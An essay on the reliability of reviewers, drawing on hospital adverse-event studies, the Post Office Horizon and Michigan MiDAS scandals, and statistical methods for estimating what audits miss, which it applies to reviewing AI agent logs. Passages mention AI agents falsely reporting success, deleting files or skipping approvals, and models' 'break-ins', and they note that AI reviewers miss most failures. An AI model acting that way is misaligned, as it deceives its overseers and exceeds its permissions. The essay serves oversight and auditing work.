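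### Nurses screen, physicians judge

Most large studies review records in two stages, as the Harvard Medical Practice Study did with about 30,000 American records from 1984. A nurse first checks each record against 18 criteria, such as an unplanned readmission, an infection caught in hospital or a bad reaction to a drug. If a record meets any of them, the nurse passes it to one or two physicians, who decide whether the patient suffered an adverse event, meaning harm caused by medical care rather than by the illness. Physicians usually rate the evidence that care caused the harm from 1 to 6, where 4 means slightly more likely than not.

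Screening saves the physicians time, but they see only what the nurses forward, so adding physicians at the second stage can't help find an event that the nurses missed.

*The incidence and nature of in-hospital adverse events* (de Vries, Ramrattan and colleagues, 2008) compared eight studies that used this method on a total of 74,485 records. The share of patients with an adverse event ranged from 3.2% to 16.6%, and kappa between reviewers ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The two highest shares came from Australia and New Zealand, where researchers counted any score of 2 or more, while four of the other studies required at least a 4. A lower threshold would produce higher figures even if care were the same in every country, though care may also have differed.

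### Thirty physicians and 319 cases

Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, gave 30 American and Canadian physicians the same 319 reports of patients who had developed problems after leaving hospital. The physicians had received the same training but didn't confer. One blamed medical care in 22 cases and another in 218. All 30 agreed on only seven cases, none of which they considered an adverse event. The median kappa between pairs of physicians was 0.26, and neither their experience nor their country explained their ratings.

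The researchers had no answer key, so they estimated one from the physicians' votes using latent class analysis. This method assumes that each case either is or isn't an adverse event and that physicians make mistakes independently. It then finds the accuracy rates that best explain the votes. By this estimate, about 46% of the cases were adverse events, and the average physician flagged 64% of them and wrongly flagged 17% of the other cases.

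If k of n physicians flag a case, the odds that it is an adverse event are:

odds = (0.46/0.54) × (0.64/0.17)^k × (0.36/0.83)^(n − k)

| Physicians who flag the case | Probability of an adverse event |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 76% |
| 2 of 2 | 92% |
| 2 of 3 | 84% |
| 3 of 3 | 98% |
| 3 of 4 | 95% |

Forster and colleagues therefore conclude that an investigator who wants to be 95% sure needs at least three physicians who all agree. But three average physicians would all flag only 26% (0.64³) of the real adverse events.

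The physicians disagreed partly because they required different amounts of evidence. One flagged 43 cases and another 218, but by the model's estimates they were about equally good at telling adverse events from other cases, with a d′ of 1.5 and 1.4. Agreeing on a threshold beforehand might have brought these two much closer together. It wouldn't have helped with the physician who flagged 22 cases, because those were slightly more likely to be cases without adverse events, by the model's estimates.

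That physician may have judged badly or seen something the others missed. The analysis can't distinguish between the two because it infers the truth from agreement. If most of the physicians had wrongly blamed the illness for harm that a drug caused, the model would have counted the few who correctly blamed the drug as mistaken.

### Agreeing with oneself and with others

In *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients* (Klopotowska, Wierenga and colleagues, 2013), a physician and a pharmacist separately read the records of 250 patients in the Netherlands, looking for harm from drugs. They then met and agreed on a list of 118 events. The physician alone had identified 32 of these, the pharmacist alone 28, and both 58. Adding the pharmacist raised the total from 90 to 118, an increase of almost a third.

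A year later the same pair re-read 25 of the records and found 32 of their original 34 events and two new ones. A second pair, equally senior and trained in the same method, read almost the same set of records. They found 36 events and the first pair had found 37, but the two pairs had only 29 in common.

Kappa was 0.74 when the first pair repeated its own review and 0.24 between the two pairs. The second figure understates how much the pairs overlapped. They agreed on 70% of judgements, but because both found many events, they would have agreed on about 61% by chance. Still, the second pair found seven events that the first had not found, and the first pair's consistency with itself did not reveal them.

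The reviewers of hospital records mostly contradicted each other rather than themselves, which suggests lasting differences in what they knew or what they counted as harm. The radiologists' disagreements seem to have been slips, because when they re-read their own scans, they contradicted themselves about as often as they contradicted colleagues.

Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, tested a committee at another Dutch hospital. One specialist reads each record and presents it to a meeting of at least four members, who decide together. The committee reconsidered 50 records of patients who had died, without access to its earlier verdicts. It had found 25 adverse events the first time and found 28 the second, including 22 of the original ones. Kappa was 0.64 for whether an event had occurred but only 0.32 for whether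 anyone could have prevented it. The committee changed its verdict on prevention for eight of 23 events, seven of them from "potentially preventable" to "not preventable".

The table groups the reviews by whether the same people did them both times. For Klein and colleagues, "different reviewers" means a different specialist presented the record to the committee.

| Judgement | Study | Kappa, same reviewers | Kappa, different reviewers |
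|---|---|---|---|
| Did an event occur? | Klopotowska and colleagues | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Did an event occur? | Klein and colleagues | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Was it preventable? | Klopotowska and colleagues | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Was it preventable? | Klein and colleagues | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| How severe was it? | Klopotowska and colleagues | 0.93 | 0.85 |

The reviewers who rated severity had a published scale that describes each grade for each type of harm. For preventability, Klein's committee asked whether, in retrospect, certain measures might have prevented the event, and the answer depends on which measures a reviewer thinks of. The kappa of 0.03 is very uncertain because it comes from only about a dozen events. If it is roughly right, the committee's verdict on prevention depended mainly on who presented the case, and the other members added little independent judgement.

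Discussion between reviewers doesn't seem to solve this. Klein and colleagues cite a study from 2000 in which it raised kappa only from 0.36 to 0.40. Klopotowska and colleagues cite research in which discussion made paired reviewers agree more with each other, but not with other pairs.

### Two methods on the same records

The Global Trigger Tool is newer than the Harvard method. Its reviewers look for 54 mostly narrow warning signs, called triggers, such as the use of an antidote or a sudden drop in haemoglobin. They read only the parts of the record around a trigger and stop after 20 minutes.

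*Is detection of adverse events affected by record review methodology?* (Unbeck, Schildmeijer and colleagues, 2013) compared two teams' reviews of the same 350 records from a Swedish orthopaedic department. One team used the Harvard method and the other used the trigger method. Each team had a nurse and two physicians, and both used the same definition of an adverse event. Together they identified 160 events, of which the Harvard team found 151 and the trigger team 99. The physicians then reviewed the events that only the other team had found, which raised the Harvard team's total to 155 and the trigger team's to 137.

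The trigger team probably missed 38 events, which it did not report at first but later accepted. It never accepted another 23. Some of the difference came from minor harm, such as a drip that leaked into the tissue around a vein, which the team often didn't count because it needed no treatment. More reviewers might have found the 38 events, but they wouldn't have settled whether a leaking drip is an adverse event.

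The experiment can't show that the Harvard method is better, because only one team used each method. The Harvard team included an orthopaedic surgeon and a nurse who knew the hospital's record system, while the trigger team came from other specialties. The time limit explains at most five of the missed events. The Harvard nurse was faster, taking a median of three minutes per record instead of eight, perhaps because reading a short record from start to finish is easier than searching it for dozens of signs.

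### What a list of triggers adds

Triggers look much better when compared with the methods hospitals often rely on. Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater ...*, examined 795 records from three American hospitals known for their safety programmes. Reviewers using the tool detected 354 of the 393 adverse events. An automated search of discharge codes, which hospitals also use for billing, detected 35, and voluntary reports from staff detected only four.

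At one hospital, a local team also reviewed all the available information about the same patients. Of the patients this team found to have had at least one adverse event, the trigger tool identified 95%, the codes 6%, and the voluntary reports none. These figures include only harm that left some trace in the documentation.

According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, the inspector general found that hospitals were no more likely to capture severe harm than temporary harm. A hospital therefore can't assume that its staff will report the worst cases.

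The trigger tool performed much worse in the study of older patients. The reviewers read every record in full and used the triggers only as an aid. Only 43 of the 118 events they found were linked to a trigger, and 35 of the other 75 were serious. Nineteen of the 83 preventable events were cases of undertreatment, such as failing to give iron to patients who had lost blood. The Global Trigger Tool officially leaves out such omissions because, as Griffey and colleagues explain, its designers expected views on what doctors should do to change as medicine advances.

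Triggers make reviewers more consistent. The two pairs in that study agreed on nine of the 11 events with a trigger, but on only 20 of the 33 without one. A hospital that judged its reviews by kappa alone might therefore look only for triggers, but it would then miss most of the events that these reviewers found.

### Which disagreements more reviewers can settle

A second reading helps when one reviewer notices a blood test that the other overlooked. Combining verdicts also helps when reviewers share a standard and err in both directions when applying it. Griffey and colleagues state that multiple reviewers miss fewer events, but say they know of no study that directly compared how many events different numbers of reviewers find.

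Adventist Health System, a hospital group, reported that it cut the number of reviewers per record from two to one after checking that serious harms hadn't fallen as a share of all harms detected. The share had risen from 40% to 49%. This is weak reassurance, because the share would also rise if single reviewers missed more of the minor harms.

When reviewers apply different standards, averaging their verdicts only averages their standards. Thirty more physicians would give Forster and colleagues a more precise estimate of how much physicians disagree. A clearer definition would help more, as would testing reviewers beforehand. In one study that Griffey and colleagues quote, reviewers had to find 80% of the adverse events in practice records before they could start. But asking a yes-or-no question may also cause disagreement. Forster and colleagues point out that care can contribute to harm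 to varying degrees, and that a wound infection is easier to attribute to care after a clean operation than after a contaminated one.

More reviewers can't make up for missing documentation either. *Adverse events in prehospital emergency care* (Andersson Hagiwara, Magnusson and colleagues, 2019) studied 1,080 Swedish ambulance records and treated missing or unclear documentation as a trigger. It came up 652 times, more often than any other trigger, and applied to 38 of the 46 adverse events. The reviewers could also record that the chart had too little information to determine a cause. Without that option they would have had to guess, and if most of them guessed the same cause, it could be mistaken for a finding.

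### From patients to automated systems

Software can log every command an agent issues, while nurses write notes when they have time, so reviewers of agents may find fewer gaps in the record of what the agent did. But omissions are as hard to find in logs as in hospital records, because an agent that never checks whether a payment arrived produces no error message.

The difference between judging severity and judging preventability probably carries over to agents too. Reviewers should find it easier to agree on whether an agent deleted a file than on whether it should have asked for permission first. To settle whether it should have asked, a company would do better to write down when an agent must ask than to hire another reviewer.

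The rule that three reviewers must agree can't be applied unchanged to transcripts in which failures are rare, because almost half of the cases in that experiment were adverse events. Suppose only one transcript in 100 contains a failure, and reviewers are as accurate as the average physician. If three of them flag the same transcript, the chance that it contains a failure is about 35%. Six reviewers would all have to flag it to raise that chance above 95%, and all six would flag only about 7% of the real failures.

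The physicians also had years of training in how illnesses and drugs affect patients, yet they often disagreed about what had caused the harm. People who review a new AI agent have had far less time to learn how it fails.

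## What happens when the reviewers do not understand the system?

At the British Post Office, people judged branch accounts without properly understanding the software that produced them, and courts convicted innocent people based on those accounts. A Michigan state agency used a program to accuse unemployment claimants of fraud. The agency referred more than 20,000 of the accusations to its own investigators, and later reviewers reversed 44% of those.

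### Missing money in Britain

Sub-postmasters run local Post Office branches under contract. Since 2000 they have kept their accounts on Horizon, a system that the technology company Fujitsu operates. In *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”*, the High Court judge Fraser (2019) explains that every four or five weeks, Horizon calculated how much cash and stock a branch should have, using the opening amounts and all the transactions it had recorded since, and the sub-postmaster compared this figure with what was actually there.

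Suppose a branch starts with £10,000 in cash, and Horizon records £4,000 coming in and £3,000 going out. Its records then show that the branch should have £11,000, but the sub-postmaster counts £10,500. Somebody may have stolen £500 or handed a customer too much. But the account would show the same shortfall if Horizon had recorded a £500 deposit twice. Counting the cash again would confirm how much was there, but the only figure for how much there should have been was usually Horizon's.

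The Post Office blamed such shortfalls on carelessness, fault or crime in the branches, held sub-postmasters liable for the money and prosecuted many of them. About 1,000 were wrongly convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. In 2015, after a BBC programme questioned the system, the Post Office told sub-postmasters that there was no evidence of computer faults causing money to go missing, but there was evidence of user actions, including dishonesty. When almost 600 people sued, its solicitors wrote that its investigations had consistently pointed to human error or dishonesty.

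Some of these investigations were very thin. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Group Litigation* includes the judge's assessment of one, from an earlier trial about the sub-postmasters' contracts. The sub-postmaster's MP had reportedly obtained a promise of a full investigation. As far as the judge could tell from the evidence, the investigation consisted of Fujitsu asserting that there was "nothing wrong with the kit".

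### What Fujitsu's engineers had written down

Fujitsu's support staff had much better information. They kept a ticket, called a PEAK, for each reported incident, and wrote up recurring problems in a Known Error Log, or KEL. Fraser considered these records a very good way to find out the truth, because the engineers had written them for each other, not for the public. In 2006 one engineer wrote that a problem had "been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks". Fujitsu blamed the user even when tickets recorded that visiting engineers or the Post Office's own auditors had seen what happened and ruled out a mistake by the user.

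A ticket from August 2000 records that a sub-postmaster moved £5,590 and £3,660 out of one till's account while that till was switching to a new accounting period. The money left in one period and arrived in another, so £9,250 seemed to have disappeared. She eventually accepted the discrepancy so that she could close her accounts. A reviewer who had only the closing account, and not the ticket, would have seen a loss that she hadn't disputed. The Post Office later argued that the gains and losses cancelled out, but Fraser found that a bug had affected her accounts even if somebody corrected them afterwards.

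Another ticket about the same bug stayed open from July 1999 to February 2002. In July 2001 an engineer wrote that this was "clearly a bug in the Supplier's Code", but Fujitsu closed the ticket under the heading "Administrative Response". By then the sub-postmaster who had reported the problem had stopped working for the Post Office some years earlier.

The codes used to close incidents matter when somebody counts incidents instead of reading them. A Fujitsu manager used these codes to give the court totals of how incidents had ended. The judge, Fraser, rejected the totals as wholly unreliable because the codes often contradicted the tickets. More reviewers could not have corrected this if they had all worked from the codes.

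Even Fujitsu didn't recognise every fault. The Dalmellington bug went undiscovered for five years and put about £25,000 of errors into one branch's accounts. The Post Office's barrister suggested that the problem looked exactly like human error to an outside observer because it was human error. The claimants' computer expert replied that a defect "made it look like a human error", and Fraser agreed.

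Nevertheless, the Post Office had found and corrected almost all of the roughly 118 discrepancies the bug caused. So people can repair the effects of a fault without understanding the fault itself, but each repair also removed a chance to notice that the errors had a common cause.

Lottery sales may be another case in which a weakness in the system was mistaken for carelessness by sub-postmasters. Lottery terminals ran on a separate computer system, and for years no automatic feed carried their sales into Horizon. The Post Office had to correct branch accounts by £22.8 million in 2007, but by less than £1 million in 2012, when it introduced a feed. Fraser concluded that the feed fixed a deficiency in Horizon and had nothing to do with careless sub-postmasters. The figures support him less strongly than he suggests, because the corrections had already fallen to £4.5 million in 2011, the year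 before the feed.

### The argument from averages

The Post Office's best argument was that Horizon worked almost all the time. It processed about six million transactions a day, and the Post Office had automatic checks and staff procedures for catching errors. Its barrister told the claimants' expert that a sub-postmaster was more likely to be hit by lightning than to suffer a loss in the accounts because of a bug. The expert pointed out that the Dalmellington bug seemed to have affected one branch five times, and that it would be very unusual for lightning to strike the same branch that often.

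The argument also uses the wrong comparison. The two sides agreed that Horizon had produced about three million monthly branch accounts. Suppose bugs caused a large shortfall in one account out of every 10,000, or 300 in total, while theft caused another 600 and nothing else caused any. For a branch with a large shortfall,

P(bug | shortfall) = 300 / (300 + 600) = 1/3

A bug is therefore very unlikely to affect any given account, but if an account has a large shortfall, a bug is quite likely to be the cause. Fraser made a similar point about the claimants, who weren't a random sample of sub-postmasters. They had sued because they believed that bugs had affected their accounts.

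The real numbers are unknown because Fujitsu had not kept full and accurate records of how many bugs there were, how often each occurred and how much each cost. A reviewer at the time therefore had no sound basis for calling a bug improbable.

### A presumption that the computer was right

English law made it easier for the Post Office to rely on Horizon. A 1984 act required anyone who used a computer's document as evidence to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, on the Law Commission's recommendation. Since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly (Ministry of Justice, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025). If a defendant can show that the computer may have been faulty, the prosecution must prove that it was working correctly.

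The Law Commission had accepted the view that most computer errors are either immediately detectable or result from data entry errors. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argues that the Commission's conclusions were wrong, and the Dalmellington bug is a good counterexample. The Post Office had supported the change in the law, according to a headline listed in Computer Weekly's *Government calls for expert views on computer evidence*.

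A defendant could hardly challenge the presumption without Fujitsu's records. Marshall (2020), in *English law's evidential presumption that computer systems are reliable*, accuses the Post Office of withholding hundreds of thousands of KELs and PEAKs until 2019. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* also blames the convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and notes that a different presumption wouldn't stop someone from misleading a court. But the rule and the secrecy reinforced each other, because the presumption spared the Post Office from having to prove that Horizon worked, and without the error records defendants struggled to show that it might not.

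### What the court and the inquiry found

Fraser concluded that bugs had caused discrepancies in branch accounts many times. The Post Office's own expert accepted that there was strong evidence of at least 12 bugs causing lasting discrepancies. The first version of Horizon, in use until 2010, was "not remotely robust". The online version that replaced it was slightly better, but until 2017 there was still a material risk that Horizon had caused any given shortfall. The system did not alert sub-postmasters to its bugs. Fraser did not decide what had caused the shortfall in any individual branch, and he accepted that the version in use by 2019 was relatively robust.

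He also found that, until shortly before the trial, Fujitsu had tried to hide from the court the extent of its remote access to the system. For years Fujitsu had lacked proper logs of how its staff used their most powerful access rights. Outside reviewers would therefore have had trouble checking whether Fujitsu's staff had altered an account, even if they had thought to ask.

A public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its report in July 2025. Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had "disastrous impact on victims"* quotes the volume's finding that senior and some less senior Post Office employees "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors. The volume mainly concerns the harm to sub-postmasters and their compensation. The other five volumes cover the history of the system and the decisions people made about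 it. They were still unpublished in July 2026, when Williams (2026) reported in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that he was some months from finishing, so much about who knew what, and when, is still unsettled.

### Fraud accusations in Michigan

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a $47 million computer system called MiDAS to identify fraud and impose penalties. MiDAS decided many cases without any staff member looking at them.

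One of its methods was to average wages. Employers reported each worker's total pay for a quarter, and the agency divided it evenly among the weeks. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining eight. Averaging gives her $500 in every week, so she appears to have fraudulently hidden eight weeks of wages, even though her employer's figure is correct and her claim is honest.

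The agency stopped letting the program decide cases alone in August 2015. It later began to review its past decisions, under pressure from journalists, Congressman Sander Levin and claimants who were suing it. Reviewers checked whether each claimant had received too much money and, if so, had meant to commit fraud. They could contact claimants for more information and ask employers what claimants had earned each week. They started with cases the program had decided alone, then moved on to cases that had also involved staff.

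| Stage of the review | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Program alone, first batch, 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Staff also involved, partial count, May 2017 | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Program alone, final count, August 2017 | 40,195 | 85% |
| Investigator also involved, final count, August 2017 | 22,589 | 44% |

The first figure comes from FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016), the second from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), and the final counts from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Reviewers reversed the findings in 43,928 of the 62,784 cases, about 70%, and the state set out to refund $20.8 million. These totals exclude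 another 4,955 cases that had already gone through appeals.

The fall from 85% to 44% may not be the effect of having a human investigator, because the agency didn't refer cases to investigators at random and the two groups may have differed from the start. The 44% is more informative by itself, because it is the share of accusations that were unsound even after a person had been involved.

A reversal doesn't prove that a claimant did nothing wrong. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency says that in most reversed cases, claimants had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. The findings that reviewers upheld are also uncertain, because the agency was reviewing its own decisions and some claimants may have had a good explanation but never received or answered its questions.

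### Was it a lack of understanding?

The two cases obviously differ in the evidence available to reviewers. Michigan's reviewers could ask claimants and employers about facts that MiDAS hadn't produced. In Britain, the disputed account was usually the main evidence of the loss, so an investigator who re-read it would find the same shortfall.

The agency's breakdown of its reversals suggests that this explains only part of Michigan's success. The breakdown covers the 6,872 findings reversed by May 2017 in cases with staff involvement.

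| Main reason for reversal | Share |
|---|---|
| The agency had averaged quarterly wages | 72% |
| The claimant supplied new information | 15% |
| Information arrived after the original decision | 7.5% |
| The claimant hadn't been overpaid | 5% |
| An appeals body returned the case | 0.5% |

In the largest group, reviewers needed no new information about the claimant. The US Department of Labor had disallowed averaging, so reviewers reversed the finding unless the employer supplied weekly wages, which employers often failed to do. An investigator who accepted averaging could have checked the arithmetic in every file and confirmed the finding of fraud, and a second investigator with the same instructions would have agreed. The result changed because somebody recognised that the method was unsound.

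This supports the claim that more review can't replace understanding, at least when every reviewer applies the same mistaken rule. But the next two groups limit the claim, because they show that independent evidence can partly replace an understanding of how the system works. A reviewer who learns from a claimant that she was out of work in a certain week can correct the decision without knowing anything about MiDAS. The Post Office's corrections of the Dalmellington errors are another example.

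Horizon only partly fits the claim. Someone at Fujitsu usually understood the bugs in many cases, but the people deciding whether to prosecute worked at the Post Office. The tickets record debates at Fujitsu about whether to tell the Post Office or the sub-postmasters about problems. One Fujitsu engineer who had the relevant tickets and was free to speak would have been more useful than ten more investigators at the Post Office.

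The Post Office also avoided learning more. In July 2016 its chief executive, Paula Vennells, asked for a point-by-point report on a critic's claims about Horizon. A senior colleague ordered an urgent review, then told staff the same day to "stand down". The Post Office blacked out the reasons in the emails it gave the court. Also in July 2016, its board approved a strategy describing the company's IT as not fit for purpose.

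Money may have influenced both organisations. The Post Office could recover shortfalls from sub-postmasters, and it described their lawsuit as an existential threat to its business. In Michigan, a fund that received penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to the Small Business Association of Michigan's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*. The agency would therefore have lost money by finding its own mistakes, and understanding the program better wouldn't have changed that, though the fund's growth doesn't prove that officials tolerated false accusations for the income.

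### Finding what one expects

Knowing how things turned out can mislead even an honest investigator who has all the records. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people a description of a historical event, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked them to estimate how likely each of four outcomes had been. He told some groups that one of the outcomes had happened, choosing a different outcome for each group. Compared with people who were told nothing, they tended to rate the outcome they had been given as more likely, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

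This tendency is called hindsight bias. The outcome participants were given also changed which facts in the description they considered relevant. Similarly, an investigator who already knows that £5,000 is missing from a branch account may see a cancelled sale or a late cash count as part of a theft, though either would be unremarkable in an ordinary month. To test this, researchers could mix the records of branches with and without shortfalls, hide the final balances, and ask investigators to mark suspicious entries. If they marked just as many in the branches without shortfalls, the entries would be poor evidence of theft.

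Hindsight also affects how we judge the Post Office and Fujitsu. A reader who knows about the wrongful convictions will easily spot the warnings among thousands of routine tickets, and may overestimate how obvious they were at the time. This is a reason to be cautious about claiming that a particular manager "should have known". It doesn't excuse the engineer's colleagues who closed the 2001 ticket, because the engineer concluded at the time that the problem was "clearly a bug".

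Instructions also influence investigators. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) examined eight accident investigation manuals. All eight assumed that an accident results from causes that combine and can be traced back step by step. The researchers argue that investigators who follow a manual will find the kinds of causes it describes, and that organisations will then fix those causes and leave others alone. They didn't measure how strong this effect is, because they studied the manuals and did not give different ones to investigators of the same accident.

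Michigan comes close to providing that missing comparison because the agency examined the same accusations twice. After the rule on averaging changed, the agency no longer found fraud in thousands of files where it had found it before. Investigators can also revise their conclusions when no rule has changed, as Anthropic did when it changed its explanation of its models' break-ins.

A form can restrict an investigator in the same way as a manual. If the form for a missing sum offers only "theft", "cash-handling mistake" and "stock error", the investigator will record a software fault under one of those headings, and a later count will show no software faults.

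## How can an auditor estimate what a review has missed?

Many audits end with reviewers finding no failures, or none beyond those they had already reported. An auditor can work out how many failures could remain, but needs to know how the reviewed records were chosen and how often the reviewers recognise a failure.

### A clean sample

If a share p of all records contain a failure, the chance that n randomly drawn records contain none is (1 − p)^n. Auditors usually set their upper bound on p at the value where this chance falls to 5%. That value is very close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. If 300 sampled records contain no failures, the bound is 3/300, or 1%.

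Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of the rule of three in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some were claiming no deaths in their series of keyhole operations. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can't rule out a death rate of 3%. The rule works well for samples of more than about 30.

A surgeon will notice if a patient dies on the operating table, but a reviewer can read the record of a failure and see nothing wrong. If the reviewer's sensitivity is s, a randomly drawn record leads to a detected failure with probability s × p, and the bound becomes:

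upper bound = 3 / (s × n)

With a sensitivity of 30%, a clean sample of 300 gives a bound of 3/(0.3 × 300), or about 3.3%. The reviewer would have to read 1,000 records to bring the bound back to 1%. For a failure type that the reviewer can't recognise, sensitivity is zero and the sample gives no bound, because it would look clean even if every record contained such a failure.

The sensitivity is itself an estimate. If the reviewer found six of 20 known failures in a test, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 12% to 54%, and the bound could be anywhere from 1.8% to 8.4%. Reading more records lowers both ends of the bound's range, but only testing the reviewer on more known failures reduces the ratio between them.

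*Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an AI reviewer that found only about a fifth of the failures in a company's transaction agents. It argues that a reported failure rate of zero can't bound the true rate without independent human data. That is right unless someone has measured the AI reviewer's sensitivity to the failures in question and found it to be above zero, in which case the corrected rule applies to AI reviewers too.

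### When reviewers find some failures

If the reviewers do flag some records, the auditor can correct the reported rate for both misses and false alarms. This also requires the specificity, which is the share of sound records that reviewers correctly leave unflagged. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

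true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a reviewer with a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 99% flags 40 of 1,000 records. The estimated true failure rate is (0.04 − 0.01)/(0.30 − 0.01), or about 10%. That would mean about 103 failures, and the 40 flagged records would include about 31 of them and nine false alarms.

A small error in the assumed false-alarm rate changes this estimate a great deal. If the specificity were 97%, the same 40 flags would imply a true rate of under 4%. The problem is worst when failures are rare. According to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), if one item in 1,000 breaks the rules and the reviewer wrongly flags one sound item in 1,000, about half of the flagged items are false alarms. An auditor can avoid much of this error by having people re-check every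 flag, removing the false alarms, and dividing the remaining count by the sensitivity.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when the reviewer is poor, because its denominator (sensitivity + specificity − 1) gets close to zero. With a sensitivity of 20% and a specificity of 85%, the denominator is only 0.05, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate moves the estimate by 20 percentage points.

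### Planting known failures

An auditor can measure a review's sensitivity by planting failures, as airports do every day. Threat image projection is software that inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag, then records whether the security officer spots it. At many airports, officers who spot too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before they can screen bags again.

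Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied an airport where officers found 88% of the threats planted in X-ray images of baggage. Fifty-one officers rated 600 of these images and judged about a third unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others were in places where no terrorist would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

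The researchers conclude that 88% probably overestimates the share of real threats officers would find. The unrealistic images alone can't explain a large overestimate, because even if officers caught all of them, they must also have caught about 82% of the rest. But officers hardly ever see a real bomb, so they may not know which images are unrealistic. The rate is more reliable for comparing officers, since those who find more planted threats also do better on their certification test.

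Software engineers have used planted faults to estimate how many real ones remain. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, trace the idea to Mills, who proposed it in 1972. If testers find the same share of real faults as of planted ones, then:

real faults = real faults found × (planted faults / planted faults found)

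An auditor can plant known failures in the logs and assume that reviewers find the same share of real failures as of planted ones. If reviewers find 12 of 20 planted failures and 30 real ones, the estimate is 30 × 20/12, or 50 real failures, of which they missed 20. Musa and colleagues objected in 1987 that planted faults are much easier to find than real ones. If the reviewers in this example found only 30% of the real failures, there would be 100 real failures and they would have missed 70.

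One remedy is to plant real failures. In the NASA experiments that Briand and colleagues analysed, the experimenters took mistakes that the documents' writers had actually made and put them back before the test. An auditor could likewise reuse transcripts of failures from earlier months, although these would include only failures that somebody had recognised.

The auditor should calculate sensitivity separately for each failure type. In the following example, the reviewers have also read 300 randomly drawn records and found no real failures.

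| Failure type | Planted | Found | Upper bound on the real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted files | 10 | 9 | 1.1% |
| Missing approvals | 10 | 6 | 1.7% |
| False reports of success | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Payments in the wrong currency | 0 | – | None |

Overall, the reviewers found 16 of the 30 planted failures, or 53%. Using that average for every type would give a bound of 1.9%, which is far too low for false reports of success. The average also depends on how many failures of each type the auditor planted. Ten failures of each type are too few to estimate sensitivity precisely, because a reviewer who finds one in ten may have a true sensitivity of well under 1%.

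Real differences between types can be just as large. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers planted errors in a table of information that people had extracted from research documents, then asked an AI model to check it. The model caught one of ten wrong publication dates, one of four irrelevant passages, and none of the 40 entries that the researchers had made wrong by swapping rows or columns. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) tested AI models on written requirements for engineering projects and found that they typically missed 89% of violations of one quality criterion and 50% of violations of another.

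Planting more failures makes the estimate for those failures more precise, but doesn't make it apply to other kinds of failure. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) makes the same point about the Rogan–Gladen correction. A larger set of test records would reduce the uncertainty, but the auditor would still have to assume that they resemble the records being audited.

### Comparing what two reviewers found

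Capture–recapture estimates the number of missed failures without planting any. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch some, mark them and let them go, then catch another batch and see what share of it carries a mark. In an audit, two reviewers separately read the same records, and a failure that both find corresponds to an animal caught twice:

estimated failures = (found by reviewer 1 × found by reviewer 2) / found by both

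At company A from earlier, all failures are equally hard to find. Two reviewers working independently each find 30 of 100 failures, with nine in common. The second reviewer finds nine of the first reviewer's 30, or 30%, so the second reviewer's 30 failures should be about 30% of the total. The estimated total is therefore 30 × 30/9, or 100, which is correct. Together the reviewers find 51 different failures and miss 49.

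In company B, where half of the failures are invisible to both reviewers, each still finds 30, but they have 18 in common. The estimated total is 30 × 30/18, or 50. The reviewers have found 42 different failures, so the auditor would conclude that they had missed eight, when they had missed 58.

A large overlap between reviewers' findings can mean that they have found most of the failures or that they share the same blind spots, and the overlap alone doesn't show which. The first interpretation is the usual one. *Robust estimations of fault content with capture–recapture and detection profile estimators* (Thelin and Runeson, 2000) explains that if many inspectors find the same faults, they have probably covered most of them. In the example, this was true only of the failures the reviewers were able to recognise.

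Planted failures can help an auditor tell whether two reviewers' findings overlap because they find most failures or because they miss the same types. If each reviewer finds 30 failures and 18 are the same, the overlap implies that each finds 60% of all failures. If the auditor then plants failures of many types and each reviewer finds only 30% of them, the reviewers may be unable to recognise some of those types. This works only if the auditor thinks to plant a type that the reviewers can't recognise.

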